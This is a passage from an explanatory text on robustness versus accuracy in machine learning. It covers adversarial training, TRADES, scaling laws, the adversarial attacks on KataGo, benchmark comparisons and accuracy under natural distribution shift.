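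The outer part of the algorithm then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. This might not lower the worst-case loss, because new weights may make a different alteration the worst one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies the update with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. For smooth functions, a small enough weight update that lowers the loss at the worst alteration also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold here, since common network components are not smooth and the search finds only an approximate maximum. The worst-case loss nevertheless fell consistently during training in the paper's experiments.

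The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure this computation in forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one for the output and two for the weight update. With a ten-step search, the search takes 21 and the rest of the step takes six, because it uses both the original and the altered image. The total is 27, nine times the computation of an ordinary step.

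### TRADES and the weight β

Standard adversarial training compares the network's answer on the altered image with the true label, so a mistake on the original image and a change of answer under attack both enter a single loss. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

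Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The imaginary X-ray classifier, which fell from 94% to 60% under attack, has an ordinary error of 6% and a boundary error of 34%.

Their training method, TRADES, minimises a loss with one term for each kind of error:

E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

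The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the original image x and on the worst alteration of it, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The search for that alteration has to start slightly away from x, because the difference is smallest at x and the gradient there is zero. The second term does not use the label, so developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

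Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes of the trade-off with points on a line, labelled positive and negative in alternating stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors when there is no attacker, but an attacker can make it misclassify every point. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES approaches the striped classifier as β goes to zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

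The change is more gradual on real images. The table gives results for a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 and a small one on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 99.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
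| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

Only β differs between the rows, so β caused the changes in both measures. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 4.4 points for each point of clean accuracy lost between β = 0.1 and β = 0.4, but by less than half a point between β = 3 and β = 5. On MNIST, robustness improved with almost no loss of clean accuracy, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

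The experiment tested one method on one network and one dataset, and other choices gave higher clean and robust accuracy. With β = 1, a larger network reached 88.6% clean and 49.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.0% and 44.7% for the medium-sized one. Standard adversarial training of the larger network gave 87.3% and 47.0%. At least part of the loss in the table was therefore due to the size of the network, and part of the loss under standard adversarial training was due to the method.

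These figures all depend on the attack. With β = 6, the larger network had a robust accuracy of 56.4% against a search of 1,000 steps, but 81.2% against another published attack with the same limit. The network trained with β = 1 did better against that weaker attack, at 84.0%, because it had higher clean accuracy and the attack found few further errors. A weak attack can therefore reverse the ranking of two models or make a useless defence look good. Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences that worked by making the gradient uninformative, and these had robust accuracies of only 0% to 15% once other researchers designed attacks to get around this.

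### Scaling up the data and the network

If a shortage of data and parameters causes much of the trade-off, large increases in both should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with more than 230 training runs, using eight networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10's training set is too small for this, so they used three image generators at seven quality settings to produce up to 100 million synthetic images per setting. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. The seven settings ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65.

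They then fitted formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. In simplified notation, one of them is

loss = A/Nᵖ + B/D^q + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, p and q are numbers estimated from the runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on image quality, and they fall as the synthetic images improve. The formula correctly predicted the losses for two quality settings that the group had left out of the fitting.

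When the images are good, extra computing is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With ten times the computing, the number of parameters and the number of images should each roughly triple. The previous record-holder had 267 million parameters and too little data for its size. With the same amount of training compute, a network with 79 million parameters raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

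The group's best network was trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, along with repeated real ones. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with β = 5, the same setting at which the medium-sized network of 2019 had 81.7% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy. Several details of training differ, and AutoAttack is a harder test than the one used in 2019, but clean accuracy rose by 12 points and robust accuracy by 23 without any change in the weight on robustness. A shortage of data and computing caused much of the loss of accuracy that seemed to come from robustness in 2019.

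The formulas predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited synthetic images as good as real ones. Reaching human performance, which the group also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the group's best network, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also assumes the same training method and type of network. The prediction is good evidence that scaling alone will be impractical, but it gives little indication of where a better method would level off.

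Robust accuracy on this benchmark has since risen by only 1.6 points, and clean accuracy has hardly changed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model for this attack limit on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. MeanSparse has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, and uses the same basic architecture as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

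### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formulas are wrong or that nobody could score 100% on the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that their best network had misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, each labelled every image and marked the label as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

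The people were right about 64% of the time on the altered images. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.3%.

The group counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some were unclear, but for 39% of the invalid images, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the network. An attack on a picture of a horse, for example, might produce something that people also see as another animal, so it makes little sense to count the network's answer as an error.

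Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human average from 90.5% to 96.5%. Invalid images therefore explain most of the human shortfall but much less of the network's. The other 1,902 images the network got wrong still showed something that people or GPT-4 could recognise.

The human estimate is rough. All three people worked on the project, and they saw only images on which the network had failed. The attack was also designed to deceive the network. An attack that searched for images that confuse a particular person might lower accuracy further, so 90.5% is not strictly a human robust accuracy. The agreement with the plateau supports the group's explanation but does not prove it, because the two figures are separate estimates with large uncertainties.

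Yang and colleagues argue that the wide gaps between CIFAR-10's classes allow a perfect robust classifier. However, the invalid images show that a picture within the attack limit can look to people like another class, even though CIFAR-10 itself contains no such picture. No classifier can match both the original label and human judgement on these images. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the search also creates invalid images during training, which would teach the network labels that no longer fit. That could lower clean accuracy, but they did not measure this.

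### Combining an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer can run an accurate network and a robust one on the same image and mix their outputs, instead of training one network to be both accurate and robust. In the simplest version, the system multiplies the robust network's probabilities by w and the accurate network's by 1 − w, adds the results for each class, and chooses the class with the highest total.

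Suppose the robust network has weight w = 0.6 in the mixture and the image shows a cat. On the unaltered image, the robust network is wrong, giving "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%, but the accurate network gives "cat" 99%. The mixture therefore gives "cat" 67% and is right. Now suppose an attacker alters the image so that the accurate network gives "dog" 99%. If the robust network gives "cat" 90%, the mixture gives it 54% and is still right. If the robust network gives "cat" only 70%, the mixture gives it 42% and is wrong, although the robust network alone would have been right.

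If an attack makes the accurate network assign all its probability to one wrong class, the mixture still answers correctly only if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − w)/w, where w is the robust network's weight. This threshold is 0.67 here. The mixture therefore works well when the robust network is very confident in its correct answers under attack and has low confidence in its mistakes on unaltered images. Raising w protects more answers under attack but makes the accurate network less able to correct the robust network's mistakes.

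MixedNUTS is a system of this general kind. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compares at this attack limit, it loses the least clean accuracy, scoring about 95.2% against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. MeanSparse is the most robust model in the comparison, but its clean accuracy is 93.6%, 1.6 points lower than that of MixedNUTS.

MixedNUTS therefore achieves a good balance between robustness and accuracy, but it is still subject to the trade-off. A combined system is a classifier, so a theorem that covers every classifier applies to it. If the features conflict as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, mixing cannot help. When the loss comes from limited data or an unsuitable method, a combination can recover some of it, but this requires running two networks on every image.

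### What a fixed perturbation limit leaves out

Robust accuracy is measurable because the limit on the attack is precise, but the limit corresponds only loosely to what people regard as a small change. Some alterations within the limit turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another, while many that exceed it change nothing important. For example, shifting a photograph by one pixel changes the pixels along a sharp edge between black and white by 255 levels, more than 30 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues classify such shifts, rotations and deformations as "unrestricted attacks" and test only bounded ones.

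The amount of accuracy lost by making a model robust also depends on the kind of change, and Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss for the rotations and small shifts they tested. A trade-off measured for changes of up to 8 brightness levels provides little evidence about a new scanner and none about Huber's third requirement, since no picture of a knee is within 8 levels of a chest X-ray.

In Go, even the idea of a small perturbation is hard to apply. Moving one stone can decide a game, while moving ten others may not matter. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore define robustness without any distance, in three ways:

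- A program is human-robust if nobody can lead it into a losing blunder that an ordinarily skilled person would reliably avoid.
- Its training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computing that can train an opponent to beat it at a stated rate. Experiments can only put an upper limit on this number, because a cheaper attack may exist.
- Its inference-compute robustness is how quickly its results against such an opponent improve when it has more time to think.

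These definitions cover any legal position, however unusual. They can therefore test behaviour far from the conditions of training, which a pixel limit cannot.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the program in these experiments, uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate who is winning, together with a search through possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself, so one of its implicit design assumptions is that its opponent plays somewhat as it does.

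Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of the program and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could submit any position to that network but had no access to its weights. Training began against early versions of KataGo with little search and progressed to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

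The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team blocked this with a rule against premature passing and trained again.

The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

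Amateurs easily beat the adversary, so its wins against Go programs come from an exploit rather than superior play. People can also learn the exploit. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum thread, RobertJasiek reported that Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of Wang's team, had beaten a strong program in 14 of 15 games.

KataGo clearly meets Huber's first requirement. Under the conditions it learned from, it plays better than any person, and more search makes it better still. It fails the third because an opponent making only legal moves can lead it into unfamiliar positions where it loses games that an amateur would win. The catastrophe is only in performance, since a lost game harms nobody. But it shows that excellent results in ordinary conditions are no evidence about behaviour in unusual ones, even for a program that can check its moves by looking ahead.

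### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable case for defence because the programs could lose some skill and still play well, the attacker can make only legal moves, and people can explain the ring attack to a beginner. The team tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest defence, starting a small share of the self-play games from positions containing rings. That share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved program. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring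 points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
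| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence that trained on attacks worked well against those attacks. After the developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to the training data, one adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then found another version of the ring attack, using 9% of the computing used to train the defended program. The programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. The versions look much alike to a person, and the same simple response defeats them, which is capturing the small group inside the ring first.

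The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary, which used 5% as much computing as the program from the nine rounds, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The main obstacle was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

Defence also weakened the program in ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo beat the program from the nine rounds in 66% of games, even though the defended program had been trained further. Tseng and colleagues say that Go has no fundamental trade-off between clean and robust performance, since perfect play does well against every opponent. The lost strength must therefore come from the training method, the finite network or the limited number of games, and a better defence might avoid it.

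### What causes the weakness in Go

KataGo's developer looked for the cause by editing positions one small change at a time. KataGo's network predicts who will finally own each point on the board, so he could see which changes made the prediction wrong. According to his posts in the same forum thread, the large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring, but not when he surrounded a group without forming a ring. At least two other programs made the same misjudgement. He suspected that the cause was the convolutional network, which has to pass information about a group step by step across the board, but he stressed that this was not proven.

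Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to test whether convolution was the cause, and conclude that it is not. The transformer reached the level of top human players with heavy search, but it still lost 2.5% of games to Wang's original adversary, which had not been trained against it. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to learn about rings. They did not test this by training a comparable program another way.

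A later experiment complicates both explanations. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a convolutional network and one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On 24 recorded games from Wang's attack, the measured probability of a successful attack was 70% for the convolutional network and 24% for the mixed one. The convolutional network was vulnerable without self-play, so self-play cannot be the only cause. Architecture seems to matter after all. Another possible cause is that rings are rare in both human games and self-play.

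The mixed network was both more robust to these attacks and better at ordinary play, winning 61% of its games against four versions of KataGo, compared with 54% for the convolutional network. However, Ju and colleagues tested its robustness on recorded attacks designed for another program. KataGo's own defences also passed that kind of test, and failed only when someone trained a new adversary against them.

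## Comparisons of many published models, under attack and under natural shift

Each training experiment followed a few networks or Go programs that one team could control. Other researchers run the same tests on models that many groups have already published and look for patterns. These models are far more varied than any one team could train, but they differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to tell what causes a difference in accuracy.

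### How much clean accuracy robust models give up

VanillaBench, which Bunzel released in 2026, covers 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary model from that of each robust one. Papers that propose a robust model rarely report this difference. They usually compare the model with earlier robust models, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether making the model robust lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10.

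The size of the difference depends on which ordinary model is the baseline. The table gives average differences in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
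|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

In the second row, the limit applies to the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels would give a distance of 1.74, so a limit of 0.5 is much tighter, and the robust models lose less accuracy.

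Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model shows how much accuracy is available to someone who doesn't need robustness. It overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model may also have a newer design and more training data. On ImageNet the best ordinary model reaches 91.0% and the median one 82.6%, and using the median instead of the best nearly halves the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of the training method.

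That match is often only approximate. For 94 of the 184 models with such a baseline, Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture and used a related one. For example, many of the robust CIFAR-10 models use the WideResNet-70-16 network but are compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. If an ordinary version of the larger network would be more accurate, the comparison understates how much accuracy the robust models lose.

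On CIFAR-100 the stand-in seems to have the opposite effect. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and VanillaBench lists it as 20.21 points below its baseline, so the baseline must be 95.34%. That is exactly the stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another large network of the same family reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the higher figure is probably a CIFAR-10 result entered by mistake. The gap would be 5.6 points against a baseline of 80.75%. The average of −14.0 from the exact matches is therefore more trustworthy than −17.5, though it covers only ten models.

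The ImageNet figure has the best support, because all 30 models have an exact match and 29 of them use no extra training data. But many of the baselines were trained with an older recipe, and a newer one might widen the gap. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the models in the first row use additional data that their baselines may lack. Raghunathan and colleagues found that ordinary networks also improve with extra images, so this difference would also make the accuracy gap look smaller than it is.

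On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy between the average newly published robust model and the best ordinary model shrank from 25 points in 2019 to less than 14 in 2024. The robust average rose from 62.6% to 77.4%, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. A few robust models had higher clean accuracy than their architecture baselines, but none by more than 0.4 points.

### Eighteen ordinary models under attack

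Ordinary models might also have become easier to attack as they became more accurate. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested this on 18 ImageNet models from 2012 to 2017, none of which had any special defence. Their attacks succeeded almost every time, so they compared how large a change each model required before it gave a wrong label that the attacker had picked. For the largest change to any pixel, as a fraction of the brightness range, they fitted the formula

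change needed = 0.062 + 0.029 ln(1 − accuracy).

AlexNet, the oldest of the 18 models, has an accuracy of 56.9%, and the formula gives a change of 0.038, or about 10 brightness levels out of 255. NASNet is the most accurate, at 82.7%, and the formula gives a change of 0.011, or about 3 levels.

This is weaker evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted the formula to only six of the models. They chose those on the frontier, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and more robust. If one model on the frontier is more accurate than another, it must also be less robust, or the other would not be on the frontier. The selection therefore guarantees a downward slope, and only its steepness is a finding. The other models fit the pattern less well. One small network, MobileNet-0.50, was among the easiest to fool although its accuracy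 was only 59.1%. Within three families of networks, deeper versions were generally more accurate and also needed slightly larger pixel changes to fool them.

### New photographs from the same source

Natural shift is a distribution shift that nobody designed to cause errors, such as one caused by a change of scanner. Researchers study it by testing models on unmodified photographs from a new source. Accuracy can fall by a large amount even when the new source is meant to be identical to the original.

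In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether a decade of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the scores. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period as the original images, and paid online workers to follow the original instructions for choosing the ones that showed each class.

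Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well. For CIFAR-10 it was

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

A network with 93.5% accuracy on the old test set should thus get about 85% on the new one, and the actual figure was 85.2%. Each percentage point gained on the old test set came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new one, compared with 1.11 points on ImageNet.

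The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the old scores, since their developers had the most earlier results to tune against. Tuning could still have inflated every model's score equally, but Recht and colleagues think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. For ImageNet, the size of the drop depended heavily on how the images were chosen. From the same pool of candidates, they built three test sets that differed in how many of the workers had to agree that an image showed its class. Nearly all the labels in all three sets were correct, but compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that best matched the original level of agreement, 3.2 points lower on a stricter set, and 2.1 points higher on the images with the most agreement.

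A simple model shows how harder images can produce a straight line. Each classifier has a skill s, the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation v, and a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((s − m)/√(v² + 1)).

With v = 1 and m = 0, classifiers with skills 1 and 2 have accuracies of 76% and 92%. If m rises to 0.5, these fall to 64% and 86%. Both classifiers face the same harder images, but the better one loses 6 or 7 points and the other loses 12. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies before and after the change makes the relationship between them exactly linear. This transformation gives the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, where accuracy has little room left to change.

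These classifiers do badly by Huber's second requirement, since a loss of 11 points is not slight for a deviation that people hardly notice. The researchers tried to avoid any change of conditions, and in a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones. Adversarial training did not help the one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Recht and colleagues tested, which fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models.

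### Separating robustness from accuracy

Since better models also do better on new images, higher accuracy under shift does not by itself show that a method improves robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

accuracy under shift − the accuracy under shift that ordinary models with the same clean accuracy would have.

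Suppose model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and model B from 90% to 76%. If the line for ordinary models predicts 67% for A and 79% for B, A's effective robustness is +8 points and B's is −3 points. B is still the better choice if only accuracy under shift matters, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is the change in a given model's accuracy under shift after applying a robustness method. A useful method should improve both measures.

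In tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most robustness methods did little to improve robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on the new test set of Recht and colleagues was 2.1 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 times as much data as usual scored −0.2. Training on random subsets of ImageNet changed a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

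Adversarially trained models did have an advantage on neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to people. A model counts as right only if it classifies all of about 20 frames correctly, so the test partly resembles an attack. The models' average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But they had lost so much clean accuracy that, for one standard architecture, they still did worse than the ordinary version, by 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

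The result was better on a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, where one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Adversarial training can therefore help with a natural shift, but robustness to attack is a poor predictor of when it will. Across the models with robustness methods or extra data, the correlation between robustness to attack and effective robustness on the new ImageNet test was close to zero, at −0.05. The correlation for robustness to artificial blur, noise and weather was slightly higher, at 0.24.

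The ImageNet-A test set consists of natural photographs chosen because a particular network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models less accurate than that network on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Later networks improved quickly on these images.

### How far the straight line extends

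In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, including both neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy under shift that a straight line explains on the probit scale.

| Training data | Test data after the shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images gathered in the same way | 0.997 |
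| ImageNet | The new test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later images, worst region of the world | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from several hospitals | Slides from another hospital | No precise line |

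In the experiments on CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, settings, training time or amount of data moved it along the line relating clean accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. Where such a line exists, a developer can improve accuracy under shift by improving clean accuracy.

Miller and colleagues explain the line with two classes of normally distributed points, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and also moves the centre by a distance β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ of length 1,

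Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) = θ·μ/σ,
Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ)(θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

Without the last term, all classifiers would lie on a line with slope α/γ. The last term is usually tiny, because a random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with any given θ. Let d be 10,000 and the other constants 1. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy then stays within about 0.1 percentage points of 95% after a typical random shift. An adversary who knows θ can choose a shift of the same length, Δ = −θ, which reduces accuracy to 74%. An adversary facing several classifiers can pick a direction that harms some and spares others, so models with equal clean accuracy can have very different accuracies under attack. This difference between random and chosen directions helps explain why results under attack and under natural shift differ so much.

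The theory also predicts that the linear relationship will no longer hold if the shift changes the pattern of variation among the inputs. Miller and colleagues tested this with the noisy CIFAR-10 images. When they replaced plain random noise with noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The tissue slides are the most worrying exception, because they resemble the X-ray classifier's move to a second hospital. The task is to detect tumours in slides that hospitals stain and photograph differently. Among models with 95% clean accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.

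A hospital can look for warning signs without labelling any of its scans by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when networks' accuracy before and after a shift follows a tight line, their agreement follows one with almost the same slope and intercept, and that when the linear relationship is weak for accuracy, it is also weak for agreement. Anyone with a collection of networks can therefore check whether agreement before and after the shift lies on a line and, if it does, estimate the networks' accuracy at the new site.

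### When better models do worse

Clean accuracy and accuracy under shift are sometimes negatively correlated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that as clean accuracy rises, accuracy under shift can improve by less and less and eventually fall. In such cases, researchers who keep only the models with the best clean accuracy, as many do, discard the models that would have done best under shift and miss the reversal.

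Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label, can together be enough to make the correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift negative. They prove a lower limit on the error of a linear classifier under shift and give the conditions under which it is large. Intuitively, a model can fit wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features. This may do little harm while those features behave as they did in training, but it causes more errors when they change.

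Even when the correlation is strongly positive, a model with higher overall accuracy can be less accurate for many of the people concerned. Suppose a weaker classifier gets 560 of 700 ordinary scans right at the second hospital, and 180 of 300 scans from patients with implanted devices. A better one gets 546 and 240 right. Overall accuracy rises from 74.0% to 78.6%, but for the 70% of patients with ordinary scans it falls from 80% to 78%.

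Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They trained between about 700 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which of them classified each shifted example correctly. They then used an optimiser to search for the subset of a given size on which models with higher clean accuracy had the lowest accuracy under shift. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between the two accuracies across models was +0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3 made up 47% of a set of online comments and 41% of the tissue slides from one hospital, but only 6% of a set of sketches.

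A search through so many possible subsets might find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by measuring the final correlation on models not used in the search. The reversal on the X-rays persisted when these models also had different architectures, though its strength changed. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets.

Wrong labels are another possible cause, since a better model disagrees with a wrong label more often than a worse model does. If random labelling errors were responsible, the reversal should be clearest on the examples that most models get wrong, but the correlation on those examples was close to zero. Random errors are therefore unlikely to be the cause, though hospitals could still differ systematically in how they label scans. The X-ray subset contained more patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs,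 so it is at least partly a recognisable medical group. Nobody has identified what the selected tissue slide images have in common.

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their October 2025 preprint that the positive correlation is often a product of pooling different kinds of examples. In the conference version they say only that it can be, and the evidence supports this more cautious wording. The linear relationships that Miller and colleagues found hold for average accuracy on many datasets. But as of 2026, there are too many exceptions to assume that one holds for a new dataset without testing it, or that a gain in average accuracy reaches every group.

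### Fine-tuning and averaging weights

Developers now often take a model pretrained on a large, varied dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. This can raise accuracy on the new task but lower it under shift. Fine-tuning reinforces any feature that predicts the label in the developer's data, and the model may rely less on features from pretraining that would have worked on a wider range of data.

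Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 without any CIFAR-10 training did not lie on the usual line, and their accuracy changed less between the old and new test images. Fine-tuning made them more accurate but returned them to the line. Miller and colleagues also cite work in which models gained accuracy and lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. This return to the line did not occur on the wildlife photographs, where fine-tuned models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

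In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, which is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) θ_before + a θ_after.

Setting a = 0 gives the pretrained model and a = 1 the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, a = 0.5 gives 0.4. For large pretrained image models, an intermediate a kept most or all of the accuracy gained on the target data and recovered much of what fine-tuning had lost under shift. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one, but the fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained one and usually stays close enough for the average to work. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original, unlike a combination of an accurate and a robust classifier.

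Part of the loss under shift therefore came from how developers fine-tuned models, not from a necessary conflict between the two kinds of accuracy. The evidence concerns natural shift, so it doesn't show that averaging would protect a model against attack.

### Four invented models

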